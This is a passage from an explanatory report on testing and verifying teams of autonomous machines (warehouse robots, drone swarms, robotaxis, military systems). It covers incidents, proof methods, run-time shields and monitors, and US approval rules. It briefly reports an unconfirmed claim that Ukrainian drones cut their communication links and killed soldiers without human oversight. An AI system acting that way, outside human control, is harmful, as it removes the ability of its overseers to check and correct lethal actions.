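| Cars stalled in a power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | Too many requests to remote staff | Emergency services and other road users delayed | None reported | Yes, through a shared support service |
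| Cars stalled, Wuhan, 2026 | Unspecified system failure | Passengers trapped, roads blocked | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Drone show, Sydney, 2026 | Position errors, which organisers linked to radio conditions | 89 drones lost | None reported | Unknown |

None of the nine is a confirmed case of harm from a learned coordination policy. This is poor evidence that such policies are safe, because few teams using learned policies work among the public and accident reports rarely include how developers produced the software. Investigators could make future cases more useful by recording whether the policy was learned, which version was running, how many agents took part and whether one agent alone could have caused the harm.

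### Patriot and the problem of rare enemies

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft.

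The friendly-fire rate was 18% per engagement but tiny per friendly flight. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers to the US military, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have a 95% chance of ending without a loss. Mistakes made up a large share of the engagements, despite being very unlikely on any one flight, because enemy missiles were also rare, at about one per 4,600 friendly flights.

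Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The Defense Science Board adds that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises. Misclassifications are far more common than shootings, so counting them in a trial gives an earlier warning than waiting for a loss.

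The batteries also lacked good links to other air-defence systems, and their largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. A defensive swarm such as CURTAIN CALL could face the same problem. AFRICOM describes only attacking drones in its test, and a trial with many more friendly aircraft than attackers would be more informative.

Some friendly fire is not caused by automation. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, and all six aircrew ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible, so there is no good reason to count this as a failure of an automated system.

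### Drone shows and failed safeguards

In December 2024, a drone at a show in Orlando hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several mistakes, including that the file containing the final flight paths never reached the drones and that the show's position was off by 7 degrees. As a result, the boundary meant to contain the drones was too close to the audience.

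This is a shared position error. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 m from the centre of rotation by about 12 m, but leaves the distances between drones unchanged. The collisions began when the drones moved towards their first formation. The pilot then let the remaining drones finish because bringing them back early seemed more dangerous, so stopping a team also needs to be tested.

At the Sydney drone show in May 2026, the operator said that a safety procedure had brought some drones down, triggering failsafe landings because their positions were no longer accurate (LBC, 2026). The organisers blamed an unforeseen change in radio conditions after take-off and insisted that no drone had fallen outside the safety perimeter, according to GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*. ATSB (2026) records 89 lost drones and no injuries. In May, it expected to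 finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that six of the drones landed on boardwalks and a bridge. LBC quotes a harbour worker who heard drones hit a concrete marina 20 m away. Landing immediately may be the safest choice over an empty harbour, but not over a footbridge.

*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) argues that an autonomous aircraft in trouble must find possible landing places, choose the one with the lowest risk to people and reach it safely. A drone that can't determine its position can't rely on a map of safe places. Teams have the added problem that if 89 drones choose the same place, they may collide above it. A test of this landing failsafe should therefore trigger it in many drones at once.

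### Drone boats

Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 endangered participants. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat. The captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop reports that the Navy stopped the test early. The AI Incident Database's *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* attributes the acceleration to an accidental command.

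Weeks later, one drone boat stalled, and another from a different manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story, cites an unnamed person who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomous software. The cause remains uncertain because the Navy and the manufacturers declined to comment. Both accidents suggest that a trial should protect its support crews as carefully as the public, and should include a teammate that stops without warning.

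### Robotaxis that react to one another

The honking Waymo cars in San Francisco are the clearest real example of a joint side effect among the nine incidents. In 2024, they began honking at one another at night in a car park beside blocks of flats. Waymo had added a feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed too close. The company said the feature worked well in the city, in a statement quoted by IoT World Today's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking*. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* explains that it set off chain reactions in a car park full of Waymos.

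A single car in the car park would not have honked, and the feature would have passed a test that counted only collisions. The honking continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that Waymo also hoped to develop a feature for recognising its own cars. A resident who filmed the car park helped bring the problem to the company's attention. A developer could have found it earlier by filling a car park overnight with cars running the new version and measuring the noise at the nearest windows.

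The power cut of 20 December 2025 did more serious harm. It affected almost a third of San Francisco and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), also knocked out mobile networks. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

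Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power outage in one city, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but their simultaneous requests for confirmation created a backlog. The company attributes most of the city's gridlock to the outage itself.

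A simple model shows how a cautious rule for each car can block a city. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute.

| Requests per minute | Requests waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Almost none |
| 19 | Few | Usually short |
| 40 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The service seems to work below 20 requests a minute, but above that rate the queue grows until the outage ends, and every waiting car may be blocking a road. This fits Waymo's experience that the same procedure worked in smaller outages. A simulation of the whole fleet and its support staff could have revealed the limit, but a trial with a few cars would not have.

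Waymo did not tell the city how many remote operators it had per car or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders would need those figures to check whether the problem could recur. The company responded to the problem by giving its cars more information about outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks, so the new version needs its own tests for harm to pedestrians and other drivers at those junctions.

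On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters (2026). Some passengers could not get out for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports. The police found no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). No cause has been published, so the incident shows only that many cars can fail at once. A safety case that assumes cars fail independently would underestimate that risk.

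### An unconfirmed report from Ukraine

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communication links, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim.

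Even if the report is accurate, it does not indicate whether the drones had learned to coordinate or whether they endangered anyone besides their targets. Drones that work without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make harm to civilians or allied troops hard to establish afterwards. A trial of such drones would need recorders that survive the attack, or independent cameras on the range.

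## What can be proved before deployment, and what needs a guard at run time?

Trials cover only the runs that testers carry out in a simulator or on a range, while a proof covers every run of a model, including those nobody thought to try. For learned teams, researchers have managed such proofs only for small groups in simplified worlds. Larger teams usually need a *run-time guard*, a simpler component that engineers check separately and that overrides the team's unsafe actions. With proofs and guards, engineers can establish a lot about how machines treat each other, but their conclusions about bystanders also depend on what they assume people will do.

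### What a proof needs

A proof needs a model of the team, a model of its surroundings and a precise property. For the blocked corridor, they might be:

- Team: any number of robots, each carrying one 1.2 m shelf, with a trained network that chooses when each robot enters.
- Surroundings: a straight corridor 3 m wide with nothing else in it.
- Property: at every point along the corridor, at least 0.8 m of width is always free.

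A worker could be trapped even if this property were correctly proved. Suppose one shelf moves along the left wall and another follows 0.3 m behind it along the right wall. Every point has 1.8 m free, so the property holds. But the straight path between the shelves is only 0.6 m wide, and a person can't squeeze sideways through the 0.3 m gap.

A safer property is that the corridor never contains more than one large shelf. If N(t) is the number of large shelves inside at time t, then

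N(t) ≤ 1 for all t.

A single shelf always leaves room for a person. The new property also doesn't mention people, which makes it much easier to prove.

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists unpredictable physical surroundings and black-box components among the obstacles to verification. In one case study, of a robot arm for catching space debris, requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. A proof has the same weakness, because it applies to the real corridor only as far as the model matches that corridor.

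### How fast the cases multiply

Ten agents with 5 actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible joint actions at every step. A fixed policy that always responds the same way to the same observations picks only one joint action in each state, so a checker needs to examine only that one. The checker must also examine others if the agents choose at random, or if the property must hold even when some agents malfunction.

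The number of possible states also multiplies with each added robot, as Gross and colleagues point out, and fixing the policy doesn't prevent this. If each robot can be in any of 100 places, ten robots have 10²⁰ possible arrangements. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

### Model checking a trained team

*Model checking* explores every state that a model can reach and determines whether a property holds throughout. If the model includes chance, the checker calculates the probability of a violation. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied it to simulated drones that learned to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each drone has five actions and can send any of 128 messages. Checking the neural networks directly was impractical,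 so the researchers checked an imitation of them:

1. They recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions.
2. They trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to make the same decisions as each drone's network.
3. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking.
4. They calculated the probabilities of 18 properties, such as avoiding collisions and capturing all the targets.

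Farooq and Iqbal could check the whole team at once only when it had three drones. For larger teams, they checked each pair separately and estimated the other drones' behaviour from 1,000 recorded runs. They then added up the pairs' collision chances, because the chance of any collision is at most that sum.

| Drones | Pairs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
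| 7 | 21 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

With five drones, the calculated chance of a collision was 0.3% per episode, below the 1% limit. The team met all five safety properties and 16 of the 18 properties overall.

These results apply to the trees, which made the same decision as the networks 97.9% of the time. If a tree and a network differ in a share ε of decisions, and an episode lasts up to H steps, then

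p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 4.2. A probability can't be more than 1, so this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 1% would require the tree to differ from the network in no more than about one decision in 29,000. The researchers instead ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%, which is good evidence but not proof, because it comes from sampling.

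Adding up the collision chances of all pairs causes problems in larger teams. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that ten drones, with a 0.03% chance for each of their 45 pairs, would total about 1.35%. The team would then fail the 1% limit on paper even if it was safe. Their error estimate for seven drones also doesn't support their conclusion that the total would stay well below 1%, because they allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. The method may still be accurate in practice, since the sum over pairs for three drones was 0.12%, close to the 0.10% from the direct check.

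For harm to outsiders, the location of the errors matters more than their number. Of the decisions on which the trees and networks differed, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within radio range. Joint side effects are also most likely in crowded places, so the trees are least reliable as imitations of the networks in the situations where a tester most needs them to be accurate. None of the 18 properties concerns a bystander. The closest is the chance that a drone crosses the boundary of its area, which was 2.1% per episode.

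*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) presents a method for checking trained agents that take turns, which scales better than checking the whole game as a single model. Warehouse robots and drones act at the same time, so this advantage may not apply to them.

### Bounding what a neural network can do

*Reachability analysis* calculates all the states a system could be in within a given time, called the *reachable set*, instead of checking states one at a time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that the calculation can run forwards from the starting states or backwards from the unsafe ones. The sets are approximate, so engineers make them too large rather than too small. If an oversized forward set contains no unsafe state, the model is safe.

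The same idea works for a single decision by a neural network. Suppose a tiny network gives the action "enter the corridor" a score based on the distance d to the next robot, and the robot enters if the score is above 2.3:

score = max(0, d − 4) + max(0, 6 − d).

The sensor reads 5 m and may be wrong by 0.2 m, so d is between 4.8 and 5.2. Each term is then between 0.8 and 1.2, and adding the extremes gives a score between 1.6 and 2.4. The analysis can't rule out a score above 2.3, even though the real score is always 2 because one term rises as the other falls. Splitting the range at 5 m gives a calculated score between 1.8 and 2.2 in each half. Both halves stay below 2.3, so the robot never enters.

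Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation. Each of Farooq and Iqbal's drones observes 14 numbers, and halving the range of every one gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 pieces to check. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the time for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In their comparison, tools that calculate bounds scaled better than exact solvers.

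Some tools map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, which helps developers decide where to retrain. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, computing an exact map took 1 hour 46 minutes. The fastest approximate tool found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

Most of these tools check one decision, but a sequence of decisions that each look harmless can trap a worker. To check a sequence, the analysis has to start each step from the set of states it computed as reachable in the previous one, so overestimates compound. If each step overestimates the set's width by 10%, the set is 6.7 times too wide after 20 steps and may include unsafe states that the robot could never reach.

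Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified systems of neural agents that remember earlier observations and act in partly uncertain environments. They were the first to verify such systems against properties with no time limit, such as "the agent always stays in a safe region". For properties with a time limit, their method was about ten times faster than earlier ones.

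Marzari and colleagues still consider verifying learned teams an open problem. They define a cooperative team as unsafe if at least one agent can make an unsafe decision, so a tool can check the agents separately. Such a check would miss the blocked corridor, where each robot's decision to enter is safe on its own. Marzari and colleagues themselves ask when checking each agent is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

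### Proofs for any team size

A warehouse may add robots every few months, so a proof for exactly seven of them soon goes out of date. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) shows that for some systems, checking a small team is enough. If a property φ concerns every group of k agents, and T(n) is the system with n agents, then

T(n) satisfies φ exactly when T(k) does, for every n ≥ k.

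The property "no two large shelves are ever in the corridor together" concerns pairs of robots, so k is 2. If the theorem applies, checking two robots shows whether the property holds for two thousand.

The theorem holds because extra agents in these systems can't make a pair do anything it couldn't do alone. A learned policy can break that condition. If a robot has learned to hurry into the corridor when a third robot queues behind it, a check with two robots will never reveal this behavior. The general problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

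*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) searches backwards from unsafe states without fixing the number of agents. One of the properties it uses as an example is almost the corridor property: two agents are never in a restricted area together. But its agents follow explicit templates, not trained networks. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, let each agent perceive its surroundings with a neural network, but a conventional program chooses its actions. That would suit robots with learned vision and hand-written traffic rules, but not a team that has learned how to coordinate.

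### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h gives every state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. The states where h is zero or more form the *safe set*. A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it if, at every moment,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. If h is a distance and α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 2 m may shrink by at most 1 m per second, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Engineers can then prove safety over any length of time by checking a condition on each moment.

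For a robot that approaches the corridor without permission to enter, a natural margin is the distance to the entrance minus the distance the robot needs to stop:

h = x − (vτ + v²/2b).

Here x is the distance to the entrance, v is the speed, τ is the reaction delay and b is the braking rate. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 + 1.125 m, or about 1.9 m, to stop. It therefore has a margin of 3.1 m when it is 5 m from the entrance, and must brake when it is 1.9 m away.

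In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) trained controllers and barrier functions together, both as neural networks. After each round of training, a verification tool searched for states that broke the required conditions. The researchers added those states to the training data and repeated the process until the tool found none. They applied the method to simulated lines of vehicles that follow a leader.

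| Following vehicles | Time to train and verify from scratch | Time when reusing the result for three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 6 | 2 hours | Not reported |
| 30 | Did not finish | 37 minutes |
| 300 | Did not finish | 37 minutes |

Reuse makes sense if every vehicle moves in the same way and responds only to its neighbours. But Zhou, Wu and Yang's theorem requires each vehicle in the new line to match a different vehicle in the verified one. A line of three has too few vehicles to match a line of 300, so the theorem doesn't cover the two largest cases. A version that lets several vehicles match the same one might well be true for a simple line, but someone would have to prove it.

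The result for three vehicles also relies on a bound on the error in the learned model of the vehicles' motion, which the researchers estimate at points on a grid. They leave communication delays, outside disturbances and tests on real vehicles to future work.

### A shield for the corridor

Engineers can prove that a separate component, called a *shield*, blocks unsafe actions without analysing the learned policy's network. The shield checks every action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones with safe alternatives. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small settings with a limited number of distinct states.

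A shield for the corridor needs only one permit and four rules:

1. A robot with a large shelf may enter only if it holds the permit.
2. The shield gives the permit to one robot at a time, and only when the corridor contains no large shelf.
3. A robot returns the permit once its whole shelf has left the corridor.
4. A robot without the permit brakes early enough to stop before the entrance, which means keeping h at zero or more.

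| Situation | Learned policies propose | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor empty, A and B arrive together | Both enter | A enters, B stops before the entrance |
| A is inside | B enters | B waits |
| A has left and returned the permit | B enters | B enters |
| A breaks down inside | B enters | B waits until staff have moved A |

The corridor starts empty, so N is 0. N can rise only when the robot with the permit enters, and the shield gives out the permit only when N is 0. Only one robot can hold the permit, so N never exceeds 1. This proof doesn't depend on the number of robots or on what the network has learned, so it still holds after retraining. It holds only if the brakes work, the sensors detect when a shelf has left, and nobody pushes another large shelf in by hand.

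Lost messages don't make this shield unsafe. A robot that doesn't receive the permit stays out of the corridor, and if the message returning the permit is lost, the corridor stays closed. However, a single lost message could stop all deliveries until someone resets the permit.

A shield can also move the harm somewhere else. Two robots that wait side by side just outside the corridor block its entrance as completely as they blocked the inside, so the warehouse needs waiting places that leave the entrance clear, and the shield needs a rule that sends robots there. The shield will also put the learned policy in situations that were absent from its training, such as long queues, so developers should test the team again with the shield switched on.

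### Drones that broadcast where they could be

Phillips and colleagues built a guard against collisions and tested it on real drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It calculates a box that should contain all its positions over the next 4 seconds, based on its current position and velocity, with an allowance of 1.5 m for satellite-positioning error.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
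3. It compares its own box with those it receives.
4. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The drones flew a pre-programmed mission to track a ground target. The researchers then ordered them all to the same point, as a faulty controller might. Over 140 outdoor flights by individual drones, including six swarm flights with eight drones, the guard detected every forced collision, an average of 3.2 seconds ahead.

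Each drone took about 500 to 520 milliseconds to check the next 4 seconds. Broadcasting took about 300 to 500 of those milliseconds and calculating the box took about 5, so a better radio would speed up the check much more than a faster computer would.

On average, about 60% of the messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages in a row, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. This assumes that each message is lost independently, but links can fail together, as they did at the Melbourne drone show. Messages can also arrive too late to be useful. In the second round of flights, the slowest message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, more than two-thirds of the time that the box covers.

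A missing message doesn't trigger this guard. If a drone's radio fails, the others receive no box from it and detect no overlap, just as if it were far away. The corridor permit is safer in this respect because a robot that receives no message stays where it is.

The method could also guard a learned team, because it uses only the drones' motion. But it predicts that motion by assuming each drone roughly keeps its current velocity. A drone that turns sharply under a learned policy could leave its box before the next update, so engineers would have to enlarge the boxes or limit how sharply the drones may turn.

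Phillips and colleagues also surveyed 330 papers on new methods for controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% tested a swarm of more than three aircraft outdoors.

### A bystander broadcasts nothing

The guard works because every drone sends the others information about where it could go. People on the ground, merchant ships and allied units with different radios don't send the drones this information. An ally could carry a compatible transmitter, but troops may not want to broadcast their position.

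For everyone else, the drones have to detect the person and assume how fast that person can move. Someone who moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 8 m after 4 seconds, so the guard needs a circle with an 8 m radius. If the drone's estimate of the person's position can be off by 1.5 m, the radius grows to 9.5 m. The circles around two people would touch if they stood 16 m apart, or 19 m with the position error, and a drone flying low would have no safe way between them.

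Assuming that people move more slowly makes the circles smaller and reduces unnecessary stops, but the guarantee fails if someone runs faster than the assumed speed. A person running at 5 m/s covers 20 m in 4 seconds.

Looking less far ahead also shrinks the circle, provided the machine can stop in time. Suppose a warehouse robot has the same delay and brakes as in the corridor example and must be stationary before a person can reach it. It has to detect the person at a distance equal to its stopping distance plus the distance the person covers while it stops.

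| Robot's speed | Person moves at up to 2 m/s | Person moves at up to 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 5.9 m | 9.9 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |

If people step out from behind shelves 3 m ahead, this guarantee holds only for the slower robot, and only if they don't run. Slowing the robots near blind corners may therefore prevent more harm than predicting people's movements better.

Engineers already use run-time checks of this kind. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes one from a simulated industrial robotics competition, where a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits from safety standards.

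The guard's response also has to be safe for bystanders, because an action that protects the machines from each other can harm a person. Braking and hovering prevent a collision between two drones, but two robots that stop side by side in the corridor trap the worker.

### Violations that no single vehicle commits

Some limits apply to a whole team. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a monitor for such limits. In one of the paper's simulations, each vehicle may transmit up to 500 bytes in a given period and the whole team up to 900. If four vehicles send 300 bytes each, they all stay within their own limits, but their total of 1,200 bytes exceeds the team's. A monitor on each vehicle does not detect this, but a mission-level monitor that combines the vehicles' reports does, and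 it identifies the vehicles that contributed to the violation.

Missing reports can hide a violation. If one of the four reports is lost, the others add up to exactly 900, and a simple central monitor reports that the group kept to its limit. The monitor from Kekatos and colleagues numbers the reports to reveal missing ones and uses a clock to detect when a vehicle stops reporting. If the evidence is incomplete and shows no violation, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of reporting that the group complied.

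The researchers tested four missions under three conditions: no fault, a lost report and a jammed vehicle. The group broke a rule in 18 cases. The monitors on individual vehicles missed all 18, and the simple central monitor wrongly cleared 9. The new monitor wrongly cleared none, although it returned "unknown" in some cases.

The vehicles planned their tasks with language models, not policies from reinforcement learning. The monitor doesn't depend on how the vehicles make decisions, so it could count the large shelves in a corridor just as well. But it detects only violations of written rules, and it generally relies on each vehicle to report its own actions correctly. It also raises an alarm without stopping anything. A shield that treated every "unknown" as unsafe would be cautious, but a team with poor radio links would hardly move.

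### Which properties are provable now?

| Property | Can engineers prove it now? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor never contains more than one large shelf | Yes, for any number of robots with a shield | Brakes, shelf sensors and the permit system work |
| Members of a learned team rarely collide | Partly, in simplified worlds with a few agents | The model matches the real team and its surroundings |
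| A robot is stationary before a person can reach it | Yes, up to an assumed speed | Sensors detect the person in time, and nobody moves faster |
| A worker can always leave within one minute | Only with a model of everyone in the building | Other people keep moving and don't block the way |
| The team never harms anyone | No | The property is too vague to prove |

Properties that concern only machines are the easiest to prove, because engineers can limit how fast a robot moves and when it may enter an area. They can't limit bystanders this way, so a proof about people depends on an assumption, such as that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s.

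Such a proof is still useful if someone checks the speed it assumes. Staff can measure how fast people move in the warehouse, including during fire drills, and the guard can record each time someone exceeds the assumed speed. If that happens every day, the proof provides little assurance about the real building.

It is often better to restrict what the machines do than to assume how people will behave. The corridor permit restricts the machines so that there is room to pass whether the worker walks, runs or stands still.

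## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and by what rules?

A proof about the corridor, a clean record in simulation and a field trial are different kinds of evidence, and someone has to judge whether together they are enough. Three senior Pentagon officials usually make that judgement for a new US autonomous weapon, and an aviation authority makes it for civil drone swarms. In a US warehouse, no regulator approves a robot team in advance, so the supplier and the employer decide.

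The rules also differ in which harms they cover. Europe's drone rules require operators to assess the danger to third parties, while the US rules on autonomous weapons focus on force used against the wrong people or objects.

### An assurance case for the corridor

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported directly with evidence. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, recommends assurance cases, among other methods.

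The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often untestable or poorly defined. "The robots are safe around people" would be one of these. A testable claim for the corridor team might be:

*In this warehouse, up to 12 robots running version 7 of the policy behind the corridor shield trap a worker for more than one minute in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shifts.*

The place, team size, version and shield are part of the claim because the evidence may not hold without them. Six smaller claims could support it:

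| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The testers know which harms matter | Workers' answers, recordings of ordinary shifts | Nobody asks the cleaners who come at night |
| The corridor never contains two large shelves | Proof for the shield, tests of brakes and shelf sensors | Staff push a shelf in by hand |
| The team has no other common way of trapping people | Guided searches, tests with a broken robot or another supplier's robots | The searches leave out fire doors |
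| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 simulated shifts | 30,000 harmless simulated shifts with version 7 | The oracle misses some of the blockages |
| The simulator matches the warehouse | Field trials with real shelves and dummies | The trials are too few to reveal a mismatch |
| The main claim stays true in service | Records of near misses, new tests after retraining | The supplier changes the policy without telling the warehouse |

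The weakest part of the evidence is usually the match between the simulator and the warehouse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as the carts that workers push, and that the real team would then trap someone in 1 of 100 shifts. This possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, to the expected rate, which is five times the limit. Running another million shifts in the same simulator would not reduce this risk.

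Real shifts would reduce this uncertainty. If the mismatch existed, the team would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 real shifts without trapping anyone. If the team completes them harmlessly, with staff ready to step in, the estimated chance of a mismatch falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and its contribution to the estimated risk per shift falls to about 0.3 in 10,000. At three shifts a day, this takes 100 days. The initial 5% chance of a mismatch is a judgement, though, and a tester who started from 20% would need more shifts.

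A known weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible for it assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe. A developer could just as easily assume that a policy is safe after thousands of harmless runs. The reviewer of a case should therefore gain nothing from approval and should look for ways each claim could be false.

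### What the US test guidebook covers

The Department of Defense guidebook covers military systems that act physically in the world, whether they use machine learning or complex programmed rules, so it applies to both learned teams and hand-written swarms. It describes two problems that matter for harm to outsiders. Removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and the performance of black-box components, such as neural networks, is unknown in untested scenarios.

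The guidebook's recommended methods include most of the kinds of evidence in the corridor case. Testers can combine real and simulated vehicles, use formal verification, and continue testing after the military has accepted a system. Adversarial testing is part of the test strategy, so a test team should plan for it well before the trials begin. Runtime assurance, the guidebook's name for run-time guards, comes under test execution. A guard can prevent accidents on the range, but testers should count its interventions, as they would a safety operator's.

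The guidebook's summary and section headings do not mention swarms, bystanders or allied forces. The closest headings concern teaming between humans and machines, and whether systems can work together. A test team that used the headings as a checklist could test each drone thoroughly and never look for side effects of the drones acting together.

The guidebook is also explicitly not a directive, so a programme can leave out a recommended method without breaking a rule. The binding requirements are in Directive 3000.09.

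### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in US weapons. It sets out when a weapon needs extra review but doesn't ban any type of weapon, as the national-security publication Lawfare points out. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to those nearby.

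An autonomous weapon normally goes through four stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
2. Testers check its hardware and software and run realistic trials, which must give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against enemies who adapt, stays within the time and area its commander intended, and is robust enough to minimise failures.
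3. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
4. In service, the military monitors it for changes that require more tests.

The directive's policy section gives no number for "sufficient confidence." It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The choice of threshold determines how many harmless runs the testers need.

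A team can harm outsiders in ways the directive does not cover. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a surveillance swarm that forces an allied helicopter off course. An armed swarm could also crowd an ally's radio channel, but this would not count as an unintended engagement because it involves no use of force.

Some weapons also need no senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, when there is little time to react or too many attackers to handle individually. A Patriot battery defending a base seems to qualify, yet Patriot is the best-documented example of a system whose automated fire killed allied aircrew. Exempt weapons still have to be tested, but the three senior officials don't have to examine the results.

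Retraining also complicates approval. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Suppose retrained drones pass allied aircraft on the left instead of the right. The mission and targets have not changed, so officials might decide that the old approval still applies. The directive requires tests of any change made after the first operational tests, but those tests would reveal this change only if they included allied aircraft.

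Outsiders can't easily check how officials apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for allowing some waivers of senior review and leaving key terms ambiguous. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Who checks the testers?

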